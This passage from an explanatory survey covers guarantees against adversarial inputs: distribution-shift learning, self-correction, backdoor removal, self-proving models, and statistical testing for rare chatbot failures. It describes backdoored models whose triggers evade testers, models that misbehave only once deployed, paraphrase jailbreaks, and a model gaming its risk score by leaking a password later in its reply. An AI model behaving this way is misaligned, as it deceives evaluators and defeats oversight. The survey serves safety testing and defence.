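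This equivalence implies that TDS learning is hard, because PQ learning was already known to be hard. An efficient algorithm for PQ-learning halfspaces would also give one for learning DNF formulas ("and" clauses joined by "or"), a problem that has been open for decades. Without assumptions about the training distribution, efficient TDS learning is therefore unlikely even for halfspaces. The same paper shows, however, that a learner can efficiently PQ-learn halfspaces under any distributions if it can request the label of any input before it sees the test set.

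PQ learning has become much faster when the training distribution is well behaved. The algorithm in *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) repeatedly looks for a region where test inputs are far more common than training inputs, and refuses to classify any input in it. It defines these regions using low-degree polynomials and the classifier's predictions. For DNF formulas with s clauses on uniformly random d-bit inputs, the running time falls from about d^√s to d^O(log² s).

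They also give the sharpest known trade-off between errors and refusals when no rule fits perfectly. If the learner may refuse a share η of ordinary inputs, one term in its error bound is the total training error of the relevant rules divided by η. When that total is 0.1%, the term is 2% if the learner may refuse 5% of ordinary inputs, but 10% if it may refuse only 1%.

Stavropoulos proposed a stricter definition of TDS learning, based on the tighter bound described above. Under this definition, TDS learning is at least as hard as ordinary learning with imperfect labels, which nobody had shown for the earlier version. To learn halfspaces to error ε from Gaussian training inputs in d dimensions, algorithms that use the data only through approximate averages need at least d^Ω(1/ε) time, so at an error of 1% the exponent is at least a constant times 100. The best known algorithm takes about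 d^O(1/ε²) time.

### What each guarantee assumes

| Guarantee | Who picks the inputs | Assumption about the function | Right to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learning | Nobody, they come from D | It belongs to a known class | None |
| Domain adaptation bound | Anyone, but the bound grows with Δ | One rule in the class does well before and after the shift | None |
| Robustness from signatures | An efficient adversary who changes a limited number of bits | The task's inputs carry signatures | Single inputs, except in the artificial task |
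| PQ learning | Anyone, with unlimited computing power | It belongs to a known class and stays the same | Single inputs |
| TDS learning | Anyone who fixes a distribution D′ | It belongs to a known class and stays the same | The whole test set |

The entries for PQ and TDS learning describe the simplest case, where some rule in the class fits perfectly. Neither model assumes an efficient adversary, unlike the samplable version of PAC learning that Blanc and colleagues studied. But in both, the learner must see the adversary's inputs before it commits to answering them, and the function must come from a class simple enough to analyse.

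The assumption about the function is the hardest to justify for a chatbot. Nobody knows a simple class of functions that contains the rule separating acceptable answers from unacceptable ones. People also disagree about that rule, and it can change between training and use, as with the newsletters.

A chatbot normally has to answer each prompt as it arrives, so it can't wait for a batch either. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest running the check afterwards, for instance once a day for an offensive-image detector, so that people can inspect the suspicious inputs and block images that got through. That works when a late correction is good enough, but not when a user has already read dangerous instructions.

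## Ways to turn an average guarantee into one for each input

The learners that refuse suspicious inputs usually have to see a batch of inputs before answering any. For some tasks, a user can instead get a reliable answer to a single input, even one an adversary chose, from a program that works well only on average. The user either computes the answer from the program's answers to random inputs, or requires the program to prove each answer to a checker.

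### Correcting a program that is right 99% of the time

A function f is linear if f(x + r) = f(x) + f(r) for all x and r. For example, let f take a whole number from 0 to 100, multiply it by 7, and return the remainder after division by 101. All sums also wrap around at 101. Suppose a program P computes f correctly on every input except 10, where it outputs 0 instead of 70. P is right on 99% of inputs, but an adversary who always sends 10 makes it fail every time.

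To find f(10), the user picks a random number r, say 25, and runs P on r and on 10 + r. P outputs 74 for 25 and 43 for 35. Subtracting gives 43 − 74 = −31, which wraps around to 70, the right answer. The method fails only if the user runs P on 10 itself, which happens when r is 0 or 10 and so has probability 2/101.

The same method works for every linear function and every program that is right on 99% of inputs. Taken separately, r and x + r are both uniformly random, so each lands in the failure set with probability at most 1%. An attempt therefore fails with probability at most 2%. The user can repeat it with a new r each time and take the majority answer:

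| Attempts | Runs of P | Chance of a wrong answer, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2% |
| 3 | 6 | 0.12% |
| 5 | 10 | 0.008% |
| 11 | 22 | 0.000003% |

These probabilities depend on the user's random choices and hold for every input x. An adversary who knows the method and the whole failure set gains nothing unless they can also predict r. The user doesn't need to know which inputs fail, or that f multiplies by 7.

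This is a random self-reduction, and using one to repair a faulty program is called self-correction. *Some Applications of Coding Theory in Computational Complexity* traces the idea to work on program testing by Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan and by Richard Lipton. Warmbrand (2003), in *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs*, describes how to test a program and then correct it if it passes.

For linear functions, the test is to pick random x and y and check whether P(x + y) = P(x) + P(y). *Analysis of Boolean Functions* (2012) states that, for functions of bit strings, if the check succeeds with probability at least 1 − ε, then P agrees with some linear function on at least a 1 − ε fraction of inputs. The test doesn't require knowing any right answers, but it also doesn't show which linear function P computes, so in the example, a program that always multiplied by 8 would pass.

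### Programs that are usually wrong

Majority voting works if the program is right on more than three quarters of inputs, as Asadi, Hirahara and Shimizu (2026) explain in *Improved Quantum Random Self-Reduction for Linear Problems*. If it is right on a fraction 3/4 + c of inputs, each attempt succeeds with probability at least 1/2 + 2c, and the number of attempts needed grows as 1/c².

If a program is right on 75% of inputs or fewer, its answers may not determine the function. Two different linear functions from bit strings to single bits agree on exactly half of all inputs. Suppose a program gives their shared answer on that half and matches each function on half of the remaining inputs. It is then right on 75% of inputs whichever function the user wants, and no number of queries can reveal which one that is.

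Users can correct much less accurate programs if they know more about the problem. Asadi, Golovnev and colleagues showed in *Worst-Case to Average-Case Reductions via Additive Combinatorics* (2022) how to turn an algorithm that correctly multiplies 1% of all pairs of matrices with entries modulo a prime into one that works for every pair with high probability. The running time grows by a factor that doesn't depend on the size of the matrices, but even for large primes it is on the order of 100 million, ignoring constants.

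Correction is much easier if the user can check answers. In the discrete logarithm problem, which some cryptography relies on, the task is to find k from g^k, computed modulo a large prime. The user multiplies g^k by g^b for a random b, which gives a random instance whose answer is k + b. The user then subtracts b from the program's answer to get a candidate for k, and checks it by raising g to that power. If the program solves only 1% of instances, 500 attempts find k with probability above 99%.

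### Polynomials and the permanent

Gemmell, Lipton and colleagues (1991) extended self-correction to polynomials in *Self Testing / Correcting for Polynomials and for Approximate Functions*. Suppose f is a polynomial of degree d in several variables, with arithmetic modulo a prime larger than d + 1. The user picks a random r and runs the program on x + r, x + 2r and so on up to x + (d + 1)r. Along this line, f is a polynomial of degree at most d in one variable, so d + 1 values are enough to determine it and work out f(x). For d = 2, the formula is

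f(x) = 3f(x + r) − 3f(x + 2r) + f(x + 3r).

Each of the d + 1 inputs is uniformly random, so if the program is 99% accurate, an attempt fails with probability at most (d + 1)%. This bound is 3% for d = 2, but once d reaches 49 it is 50% and no longer guarantees that the majority is right.

The permanent of a matrix has the same terms as the determinant, but all with plus signs, so a 2 × 2 matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d) has permanent ad + bc. For an n × n matrix, the permanent is a polynomial of degree n in the entries, so a user can find it for any matrix M with a program that is right on most matrices. The user picks a random matrix R, runs the program on M + R, M + 2R, ..., M + (n + 1)R, and interpolates from the answers to get the permanent of M. If the program is right on all but a share 1/(3n) of matrices, all n + 1 answers are right about two thirds of the time. For n = 100, this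 takes 101 runs of a program that is right on 99.67% of matrices.

Computing the permanent is at least as hard as solving any problem in NP. If no efficient algorithm computes it for every matrix, then every efficient algorithm fails on more than 1/(3n) of random n × n matrices. Nobody knows a similar argument for SAT, and a theorem of Feigenbaum and Fortnow is strong evidence that the simplest kind does not exist.

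### Why safe behaviour lacks this structure

Self-correction requires a formula that gives the answer for any input in terms of the answers for other inputs. Each of those other inputs, taken separately, must follow the distribution for which the program has its average-case guarantee. Under the c-fold rule, a somewhat different distribution also works, but each query may then fail up to c times as often.

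*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) shows why the second requirement matters, using the example of a program that adds numbers modulo n but is wrong on a random 15% of input pairs. To add x and y, the user picks a random u, has the program compute x + u and y − u, and then has it add the results. This works because the errors are random. But the last query is always a pair whose sum is x + y, so an adversary who corrupted only the pairs with that sum, 1/n of all pairs, would defeat the correction every time.

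For a chatbot, the first requirement already fails. Nobody knows how to compute the right response to a request for dangerous instructions from the right responses to randomly chosen prompts. Adding random characters to the request would only produce gibberish. Asking the chatbot several paraphrases and taking a majority vote may help in practice, but the paraphrases all depend on the original request, so an adversary can look for a request where the chatbot fails on most of the paraphrases too. Good average performance on ordinary prompts does not rule out such a request.

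### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Even when a backdoor is undetectable, the buyer of a model may be able to remove it by self-correction. Goldwasser and colleagues compare this to washing your hands, which removes germs whether or not you can see them.

One approach aims to correct the seller's model so that the result is essentially the same whichever accurate model the seller supplied. The seller then has almost no control over the answer to any particular input, although the corrected model can still make mistakes that the seller did not plant. The seller's model must be accurate on average, which the buyer can test with random labelled examples. The true labels must also be close to a function with suitable structure. The buyer generally has to assume this, and the guarantee may fail if the assumption is wrong.

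One method applies to yes-or-no labels on uniformly random bit strings. Any function of such strings is a weighted sum of parities, where a parity depends only on whether the number of 1s among certain bits is even or odd. The method requires every weight of the true function to be either zero or at least some τ in size. If the model's seller changes the answers on very few inputs, each weight changes only slightly, so the seller can't hide a large weight or create one. The buyer finds the parities with large weights by querying the model, then estimates those weights from trusted data.

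Small decision trees have this structure, but the accuracy requirement is strict. For trees that ask at most 6 questions about 64 input bits, τ is 1/32, and the theorem applies only if the seller's model errs on at most one input in about 147,000.

For models that predict numbers from real-valued inputs, subtracting a random r from x doesn't work, because the result can fall outside the range of valid inputs. If the true function is close to linear, the buyer can pick two random points on a line with x, each uniformly distributed on its own. The buyer then extends the line through the model's predictions at those points to estimate the value at x, repeats this several times and takes the median of the estimates.

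With many input variables, this correction magnifies small errors. If x is the centre of a 100-dimensional ball, a random point lies on average 99% of the way to the surface. The two points are therefore usually close together and far from x, so a small error in either prediction becomes a large one at x. With 100 variables, the model must be within 50 cents of the true value on most inputs to guarantee that the corrected prediction is within $1,000. Goldwasser and colleagues also give a version in which errors grow somewhat less, but it requires trusted data and harmless noise in the true labels.

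The problem is worse for polynomials, and no method can avoid it entirely. In 100 dimensions, the polynomial (1 − |x|²)² is below 0.01 on 99.5% of the unit ball but equals 1 at the centre. If this is the true function, a model that always outputs 0 is almost right on nearly all of the ball. The same model would be exactly right if the true function were 0, so querying the model cannot reveal the error at the centre.

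These methods differ from randomized smoothing, a common defence that runs the model on slightly altered copies of the input x and combines the answers. Smoothing relies on the model being right on most inputs near x, but a malicious seller can corrupt the model on all of those inputs with no noticeable loss of average accuracy. In self-correction, each query follows the ordinary input distribution, so it is rarely one of the corrupted inputs.

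If the true labels have no pattern, the model's answers to other inputs give no information about x. Goldwasser and colleagues show that removing a backdoor is then no easier than training a new model from scratch. They leave open whether common real-world data, such as images or text, has structure that a buyer could use.

### Models that prove their answers

A user can also demand a proof with each answer. Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, call a model self-proving if it usually gives a right answer and then convinces a checker that it is right. The paper appeared at the NeurIPS conference in 2025 as *A Theory for Worst-Case vs. Average-Case Guarantees for LLMs*.

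The checker is a fixed, efficient program that people write for one task. It receives the input x and the model's answer y, may ask the model questions over several rounds, and then accepts or rejects y. Two numbers describe how well this works:

- The model's verifiability β is the probability that the checker accepts its answer when x comes from a stated distribution D. This is an average-case guarantee about the model.
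- The checker's soundness error s is the highest probability with which it accepts a wrong answer. This limit holds for every input and every wrong answer, even if whoever tries to convince the checker has its source code and unlimited computing power.

Together, β and s give a lower bound on the model's accuracy under D. The probability β that the checker accepts is the probability that it accepts a right answer plus the probability that it accepts a wrong one. The first is at most the model's accuracy and the second is at most s, so the accuracy is at least β − s. With β = 96% and s = 1%, the model is right at least 95% of the time. Measuring β requires only running the checker on fresh inputs, without an answer key.

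The checker must also be complete, meaning that an ideal prover could always get it to accept the right answer. Such checkers exist for every yes-or-no problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, but the ideal prover may need far more computation than any real model has.

Amit and colleagues propose two training methods. In the first, transcript learning, the developer collects conversations in which the checker accepted a correct answer and trains the model to reproduce the prover's side. An efficient prover for the task can supply these conversations. The developer can also start from solutions and construct problems to match, but the model may then learn quirks of the construction.

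In reinforcement learning from verifier feedback, the model produces its own answers and proofs, the verifier accepts or rejects them, and training makes the accepted ones more likely. This requires no example proofs, but the model must already produce some that the verifier accepts, or there would be nothing to reinforce. A developer can therefore start with transcript learning to get the model to that point.

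Amit and colleagues proved that transcript learning reaches any desired level of verifiability with enough examples, if suitable model weights exist. The proof assumes a concave training objective, which roughly means that training can't get stuck at a poor solution. This assumption doesn't hold for neural networks in general. They left open whether the reinforcement learning method converges.

### The greatest common divisor experiment

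To test the idea, Amit and colleagues trained small language models to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers, the largest whole number that divides both. The proof is two integers, a and b. If the inputs are 212 and 159 and the answer is 53, a valid proof is a = 1 and b = −1. The checker confirms that 1 × 212 − 1 × 159 = 53 and that 53 divides both inputs.

The checker's soundness error is zero, meaning that no proof can make it accept a wrong answer. It accepts an answer only if the answer divides both inputs and is a sum of their multiples. An answer that divides both inputs can't be larger than their greatest common divisor. The greatest common divisor divides every sum of the inputs' multiples, so the answer is also a multiple of it. The answer must therefore equal the greatest common divisor.

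Amit and colleagues trained the 6.3-million-parameter models from scratch on pairs of numbers up to 10,000, with small numbers more common than large ones. They then tested the models on 1,000 new pairs from the same distribution.

| Training | Right answers | Answers with a valid proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | Not applicable |
| Transcript learning | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Transcript learning, then verifier feedback | 98.9% | 78.3% |
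| Transcript learning with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

After plain transcript learning, the model gave the right answer but no valid proof for over a third of the pairs. Verifier feedback narrowed the gap but took more than a month on a single graphics processor. Adding intermediate steps of Euclid's algorithm, the standard method for this problem, to the training examples was much more effective. The models also proved answers for some pairs that needed more steps than the examples showed, so they had not merely learned to copy the algorithm up to that point.

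The experiment demonstrates the training methods on a task that ordinary software already solves perfectly. The test pairs were also random, so the success rates don't measure performance on pairs an adversary would choose. The checker's guarantee does cover those pairs, because it follows from a proof about the checker.

### What the checker guarantees against an adversary

An adversary can look for inputs on which the model cannot prove its answer, and may find some on which it never succeeds. A user who accepts only proven answers would get no answer on those inputs, but the checker would still accept a wrong answer with probability at most s. Asadi and colleagues (2026) describe the general principle that a perfect checker turns a program that sometimes errs into an errorless one, because the user can replace every rejected answer with "no answer".

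The guarantee also covers a backdoored model, because soundness holds no matter who trained the model. An attacker with the right key could make the model stop proving its answers, but could not make the checker accept a wrong answer with probability greater than s. If a question has several right answers, though, the attacker could still choose which one the model gives. For example, a bank's checker might confirm that a payment plan meets every legal requirement, while a backdoor makes the model choose the legal plan that is worst for the customer.

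If s is above zero, an adversary may be able to keep submitting wrong answers until the checker accepts one. The user can make this less likely by requiring the checker to accept the same answer in several independent runs. With s = 1% and five runs, the chance of accepting a wrong answer is at most one in 10 billion per attempt.

Using the checker only in training does not guarantee that each answer is correct. Amit and colleagues describe reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, now a common way to train language models, as an implementation of their second method. A model trained this way may be more accurate on average, but a user who doesn't run a sound checker on an answer has no guarantee for that answer.

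### Where a right answer has a precise definition

Self-correction needs a formula that the right answers satisfy, and a sound checker needs a precise definition of a right answer. Mathematical proofs already meet the second condition. A model can write its proof in the formal language of Lean, a program that checks every step. Lean rejects an invalid proof no matter who or what wrote it. Amit and colleagues count models that write Lean proofs as self-proving, and Paradise's lecture *Self-Proving Models* (2026) lists several such systems. The user still has to trust Lean and, as Matthew Green noted about computer-verified proofs, check that the formal statement expresses the intended theorem.

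"Harmless" has no comparable definition. Amit and colleagues extend their definition to tasks with several right answers, so it can accommodate a prompt with many harmless responses. But somebody would still have to write a checker and prove that it rejects every harmful response. Whether an explanation of how a poison works is harmful can depend on who is asking and what they already know, and the checker may have neither piece of information. A developer could check perfectly for something narrower, such as a list of forbidden phrases, but a harmful response that avoided those phrases would still pass.

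Developers can also use a person or another language model as the checker, but then they have no proof of soundness. *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes a theory in which a false claim survives each round of questioning with probability at most q, and therefore survives T rounds with probability at most q^T. With q = 1/2, ten rounds would let through at most about one false claim in a thousand. But if the checker consistently misses some kind of error, such an error can survive every round. For its experiments with language models as checkers, *Trust but Verify* claims no formal soundness and tests only whether the checkers' verdicts separate reliable answers from unreliable ones.

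*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) does not assume that the checker is ideal or that rounds are independent, and it separately bounds the effect of each assumption failing. Using these bounds requires an estimate of how often the checker errs. If that estimate comes from ordinary inputs, the guarantee again holds only on average, and an adversary can look for inputs on which the model answers wrongly and the checker accepts the answer.

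## What passing sampled tests shows about rare failures

When nobody can write a sound checker for a task, developers mostly rely on sampled tests. They draw inputs from a distribution T, run the system on them and count the failures. If there are none, they can put an upper limit on the failure rate, but only for inputs drawn from T, and the limit falls slowly as they run more tests.

### What n clean tests prove

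If a system's failure rate under T is p, the probability that n independent tests all pass is (1 − p)^n, which is at most e^(−pn). When p = 3/n, this bound is e^(−3), or about 5%. So if the failure rate were 3/n or higher, testers would have at least a 95% chance of seeing a failure. If they see none, they can conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3/n. The 95% confidence means that, whatever the true rate is, testers who apply this rule make a false claim at most 5% of the time.

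| Failure rate to rule out | Clean tests for 95% confidence | Clean tests for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,600 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 460,000 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 4.6 million |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 4.6 billion |

Testers need about three million samples to have a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-a-million failure at least once. With one million samples, they would miss it 37% of the time.

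Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, point out that near-perfect benchmark scores can hide the difference between a system that is 99.9% reliable and one that is 99.999% reliable. The second system fails a hundred times less often, but demonstrating its reliability takes a hundred times as many tests without a failure.

The rule also assumes that the tests are independent and that testers recognise every failure. If testers write 100 paraphrases of each of 1,000 requests, the 100,000 tests may provide little more evidence than 1,000 independent ones. If their grading program catches only half of the failures, the limit doubles to 6/n. If a test fails and the developers fix the problem, they need a new sample before they can claim 3/n, because they have fitted the system to the old tests.

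Even a valid limit on the failure rate is an average over prompts, so the rate for any single prompt can be much higher. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five models 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, always choosing its most likely next word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. When they drew 10,000 random answers to each request from the same model, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

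### A trigger that is rare in tests and common in use

Srivastava calculated how far wrong an estimate can be if a model misbehaves only on inputs with a certain trigger. The bounds use four quantities:

- ε is the probability that a test input carries the trigger (or an upper limit on it).
- δ is the probability that an input in use carries the trigger (or a lower limit on it).
- m is the number of test queries.
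- L is the difference between the model's average loss on trigger inputs and on other inputs, where loss is a measure of harm from 0 to 1. If the model always fails on triggers and never fails otherwise, L = 1.

The testers want to estimate the model's average loss in use. The first bound is for passive testers, who only draw inputs at random from the test distribution. However they calculate their estimate, its expected error is at least

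(δL/4)(1 − ε)^m

for either the model with the trigger or a safe model that behaves identically on all other inputs.

With probability (1 − ε)^m, no test input carries the trigger. The two models then give the same answers, so the testers must give the same estimate for both, although the true values differ by at least δL. The two errors therefore add up to at least δL, so one of them is at least δL/2. Srivastava's proof uses a cruder step and gives a bound of δL/4.

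For example, let ε be one in a million, δ 10%, L = 1 and m = 100,000. All the tests pass with a probability of about 90%. The 3/n rule then correctly gives a failure rate below 0.003% under the test distribution, but the model fails on 10% of inputs in use. Under the bound, any estimate is off by at least 2.3 percentage points on average for one of the two models. With three million tests, this minimum falls to 0.12 percentage points.

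The passive bound depends on testers never looking beyond their sample. In one of Srivastava's examples, a self-driving car's test data contain hardly any snow, but its owner drives in snow every day. Testers who thought of snow could test the car in it.

Red-teamers do choose their inputs, and they learn from earlier answers. For such adaptive testers, Srivastava gives the bound

(εL/4)(1 − mε).

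The proof uses a random hash function to choose the trigger set, which includes each input with probability ε. The function is random enough that the answers to earlier queries give no information about the next one. Each new query therefore hits the trigger with probability ε, however the testers choose it, and the probability that at least one of m queries hits it is at most mε.

In the example, the adaptive bound is about 0.00002 percentage points, 100,000 times smaller than the passive one, because it contains ε where the passive bound has δ. Srivastava remarks that the hash construction cannot make the trigger common in use. For any deployment distribution chosen without knowledge of the hash function, the trigger's expected probability in use is also ε. The bound therefore doesn't show that a red team would miss a danger that many users run into. Showing that requires someone who knows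 where the triggers are, as in Srivastava's trapdoor theorem.

Both bounds concern worst-case models, and Srivastava says they don't imply that typical trained models have such triggers. The bounds also assume that the unsafe model behaves perfectly on every input without the trigger. Testers might notice signs of the problem in a real model, for example if it is slightly more willing to help with harmful requests that resemble the trigger.

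### What access to the model's internals adds

Testers who can read a model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing an input) may be able to build a probe, a program that guesses from them whether the trigger is active. Srivastava measures the quality of a probe by γ, the share of trigger inputs it flags plus the share of other inputs it correctly leaves alone, minus 1. A coin toss has γ = 0 and a perfect probe has γ = 1. To estimate the average loss in use to within r, with probability at least 1 − η, the theorem asks for

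(18/(γ²r²)) · ln(12/η)

inputs from the test distribution and as many from the deployment distribution. With a probe that is right 90% of the time on both kinds of input, an error of one percentage point and 95% confidence, that is about 1.5 million of each.

This number doesn't depend on ε, so it doesn't grow as triggers get rarer. But the theorem assumes the testers have inputs from deployment, which the passive bound does not. If they can grade the model's answers to those inputs, they don't need a probe, because about 18,000 graded answers give an equally good estimate by the same kind of calculation.

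A probe could still help testers who can run the model on deployment inputs but lack the resources to grade the answers. They would have to learn from the test inputs how harmful the model is when triggered. Srivastava's proof assumes every test input is informative about this, but if ε is one in a million, 1.5 million test inputs contain only one or two triggers. The theorem also assumes the probe already exists, but building one may be infeasible if a trainer has hidden a backdoor.

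### Estimating failures too rare to sample

Testers can also use the model's internals to estimate failure rates too low for ordinary sampling to measure. The main method, importance sampling, draws inputs from a second distribution that makes failures more common and then corrects for the change. If every failing input is 100,000 times as likely under the second distribution as under T, each one counts as 1/100,000 of a failure. If 10% of the samples fail, the estimated failure rate under T is then one in a million. A few hundred samples can be enough for this estimate.

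In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) compared importance sampling with a method that doesn't need to find any failing inputs. They used small transformers with one, two and four layers. The rare event was the model ranking a particular token (a word or piece of a word) as the most likely to come next. They defined eight input distributions, such as random English words or fragments of Python code, and ran about 4.3 billion inputs from each to find the true probabilities. They then chose up to 256 tokens per distribution with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, and allowed each method about 65,000 samples.

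The alternative to importance sampling was extrapolating from activations. The better of two versions splits the model's final activations for each input into two parts, then combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,000 real sets of activations into 4.3 billion artificial ones. The estimate is the share of these that would produce the target token. The estimate is accurate only if the two parts are independent.

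| Method, on the four-layer model | Typical error |
|---|---|
| Better importance sampling method | Factor of 5 |
| Better activation method | Factor of 9 |
| Best constant guess | Factor of 14 |

These figures are root-mean-square errors on a logarithmic scale, calculated from Wu and Hilton's results. They include a correction that Wu and Hilton fitted using the true probabilities of other tokens, which nobody would know in practice.

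*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) repeated the comparison without this correction. Importance sampling often found no failing input for the rarest tokens, so it estimated zero, which is a dangerous mistake in a safety test. The activation method avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens.

Parulekar and Liu's own method also works on activations. It starts with typical ones, keeps those closest to producing the target token, replaces the rest with altered copies of those it kept, and repeats. If each round keeps half and it takes 20 rounds to reach the target, the estimated probability is (1/2)²⁰, or about one in a million. These estimates were less biased than those of the older activation method, but their errors varied more from token to token. When Parulekar and Liu penalised underestimates heavily,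 the older method scored better because it tends to overestimate.

Importance sampling has to find failures to estimate their probability, so it doesn't work when no efficient search can find them. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic hash function. Finding an input that produces a particular 256-bit output is infeasible, but treating the function as random gives an estimate of about 2⁻²⁵⁶ for the probability of that output. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* argues for methods that don't need to find failures, because the input space may be too large to search for every kind of catastrophic behaviour. Developers could also train a model to lower the estimated probability of failure. With importance sampling, this means training on the failures found, while other methods might also reduce failures that nobody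 has found.

Researchers at the same organisation have since shown that it is possible to estimate without sampling, at least for very simple networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) start from the means, variances and similar statistics of the inputs and use the weights to calculate how these change from layer to layer. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, this method was in some cases over 100 times as efficient as sampling, and its advantage grew as the event became rarer. But unlike a trained language model, these networks had random, untrained weights and Gaussian inputs.

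### Rare answers to a single prompt

A chatbot that chooses its words at random can also fail on a prompt in only one run out of thousands. To estimate how often, Angell and colleagues apply importance sampling to the answers instead of the prompts. While the model writes, they add to its activations the difference between its average activations on harmful and harmless examples. The resulting unsafe copy produces harmful answers more often. They weight each answer by how likely the original model was to write it.

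The method matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. Angell and colleagues could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 answers. They checked their estimates against only 10,000 ordinary answers per request, which is too few to confirm much smaller probabilities. The method also needs the model's weights and a program to classify which answers are harmful.

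Importance sampling can give a badly wrong estimate if the unsafe copy fails in different ways from the original. A comment on the forum post *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts* describes this problem in a related method that extrapolates from blends of the original model and a second one. The second model might say "numbskull" more often than the original does, but "buffoon" no more often. If the original says "buffoon" once in 10,000 answers and "numbskull" once in a million, testers who see only "numbskull" would estimate the rate of insults at one in a million, about 100 times too low, and nothing in their samples would reveal the mistake. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls the problem under-coverage and warns that an estimate can collapse even when the second model fails often.

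Other methods avoid a second model. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model and regularly shift the sampling budget towards unfinished answers whose activations suggest they will end in failure. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) adapts methods from statistical physics, though Angell and colleagues note that its experiments concern the readability of a small model's stories, not safety.

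### Forecasting the worst prompt in a larger deployment

Another approach is to look at how close each test prompt comes to causing a failure, and extrapolate. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) define a prompt's elicitation probability as the probability that the model's answer shows some unwanted behaviour. They want to predict the highest elicitation probability among n deployment prompts from a much smaller number of test prompts.

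Their method converts each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p), plots the ten highest scores against the logarithm of how rare such scores are, and fits a straight line through them. If one test prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴, the exponent has shrunk by a third, from −6 to −4. If the line continues, the exponent shrinks by another third with every tenfold increase in prompts, so the worst of 10,000 prompts should have a probability of about 10^−2.7, or 0.2%, and the worst of 100,000 about 10^−1.8, or 1.7%.

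Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tested this on four Claude models. Another model wrote prompts asking how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst case among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability that a model would produce one specific harmful sentence, rather than any harmful answer.

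| | Line through the top ten scores | Bell curve fitted to all scores |
|---|---|---|
| Average error | Factor of 50 | Factor of 250 |
| Share of forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |

The factors come from average errors of 1.7 and 2.4 orders of magnitude. Forecasts from the line were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% when going from 900 prompts to 90,000. Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance of seeing the harmful sentence at least once in up to 500,000 answers. Their average error was 1.3 orders of magnitude when they started from 1,000 prompts. Real deployments are thousands of times larger, and nobody has checked whether the line continues that far.

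The method did worse on prompts from real users. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) measured the probability that a reply to prompts marked as toxic, taken from a collection of chatbot conversations, would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the worst case was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. It was too low by a factor of about 60 in one test set, which they chose to show a large error.

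The forecast can be too low for two reasons. The scores may rise faster than a straight line at the extreme, or the deployment may include a rare kind of prompt that the test set lacks. In one experiment, a model had to keep a password secret, and 0.32% of the prompts were specially optimised attacks. A test set of 44 prompts usually contained none of these attacks, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. The forecast then failed even though both sets came from the same distribution.

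Schwarzer and Niekum's remedy is to train the model itself so that its worst scores fall close to the line. In the password experiment, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and also made leaks much rarer. But the training needs a large set of prompts like those in deployment, including the rare kinds. They also warn that a model trained on a risk score may learn to lower the score without becoming safer, for instance by leaking the password later in its reply.

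### Which adversaries an estimate covers

Each of these estimates applies only to a particular distribution of prompts or to a single prompt. An estimate for a single prompt holds no matter who sends it, but an adversary can change the wording. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 harmless-looking paraphrases of each request. When they asked Phi-4, a Microsoft model, for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, the estimated probability of a harmful answer was about one in a million. For the most effective paraphrase, it was 19%, about 200,000 times as high.

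Forecasting failures over many prompts doesn't solve this problem. Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution and that adversaries don't adapt to the model. Their forecast can therefore help predict how successful an attacker would be after running the testers' prompt-writing program 90,000 times. It doesn't apply to an attacker who uses a better program, unless someone can bound how much more often that program produces each failing prompt, as the c-fold rule requires.

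Schwarzer and Niekum proved that even when two distributions of risk scores are almost identical, their worst cases can be arbitrarily far apart in a large enough deployment. In the password experiment, the squared error rose from 3.1 to 13.8 when they drew the test prompts only from the mildest family of attacks and the deployment prompts from the others.

Wu and Hilton suggest testing on a distribution wide enough to give every possible deployment input some probability. They were thinking of a model that checks for signs of being in training and misbehaves only in deployment. If a prompt has probability q under the wide distribution and the model always fails on it, the failure rate on that distribution is at least q. Showing that the rate is below q would therefore show that the model doesn't always fail on that prompt, whoever sends it.

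This is difficult because q is extremely small. Wu and Hilton's models have a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens, so if T is uniform over prompts of 100 tokens, each prompt has a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁶⁸. By the 3/n rule, testers would need about 3 × 10⁴⁶⁸ clean samples to bound the failure rate at that level. The benchmark for estimation methods only goes down to 10⁻⁹. Wu and Hilton add that a catastrophe would have to be defined so strictly that the model could never meet the definition by accident.

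## Attacks on current models and failures after deployment

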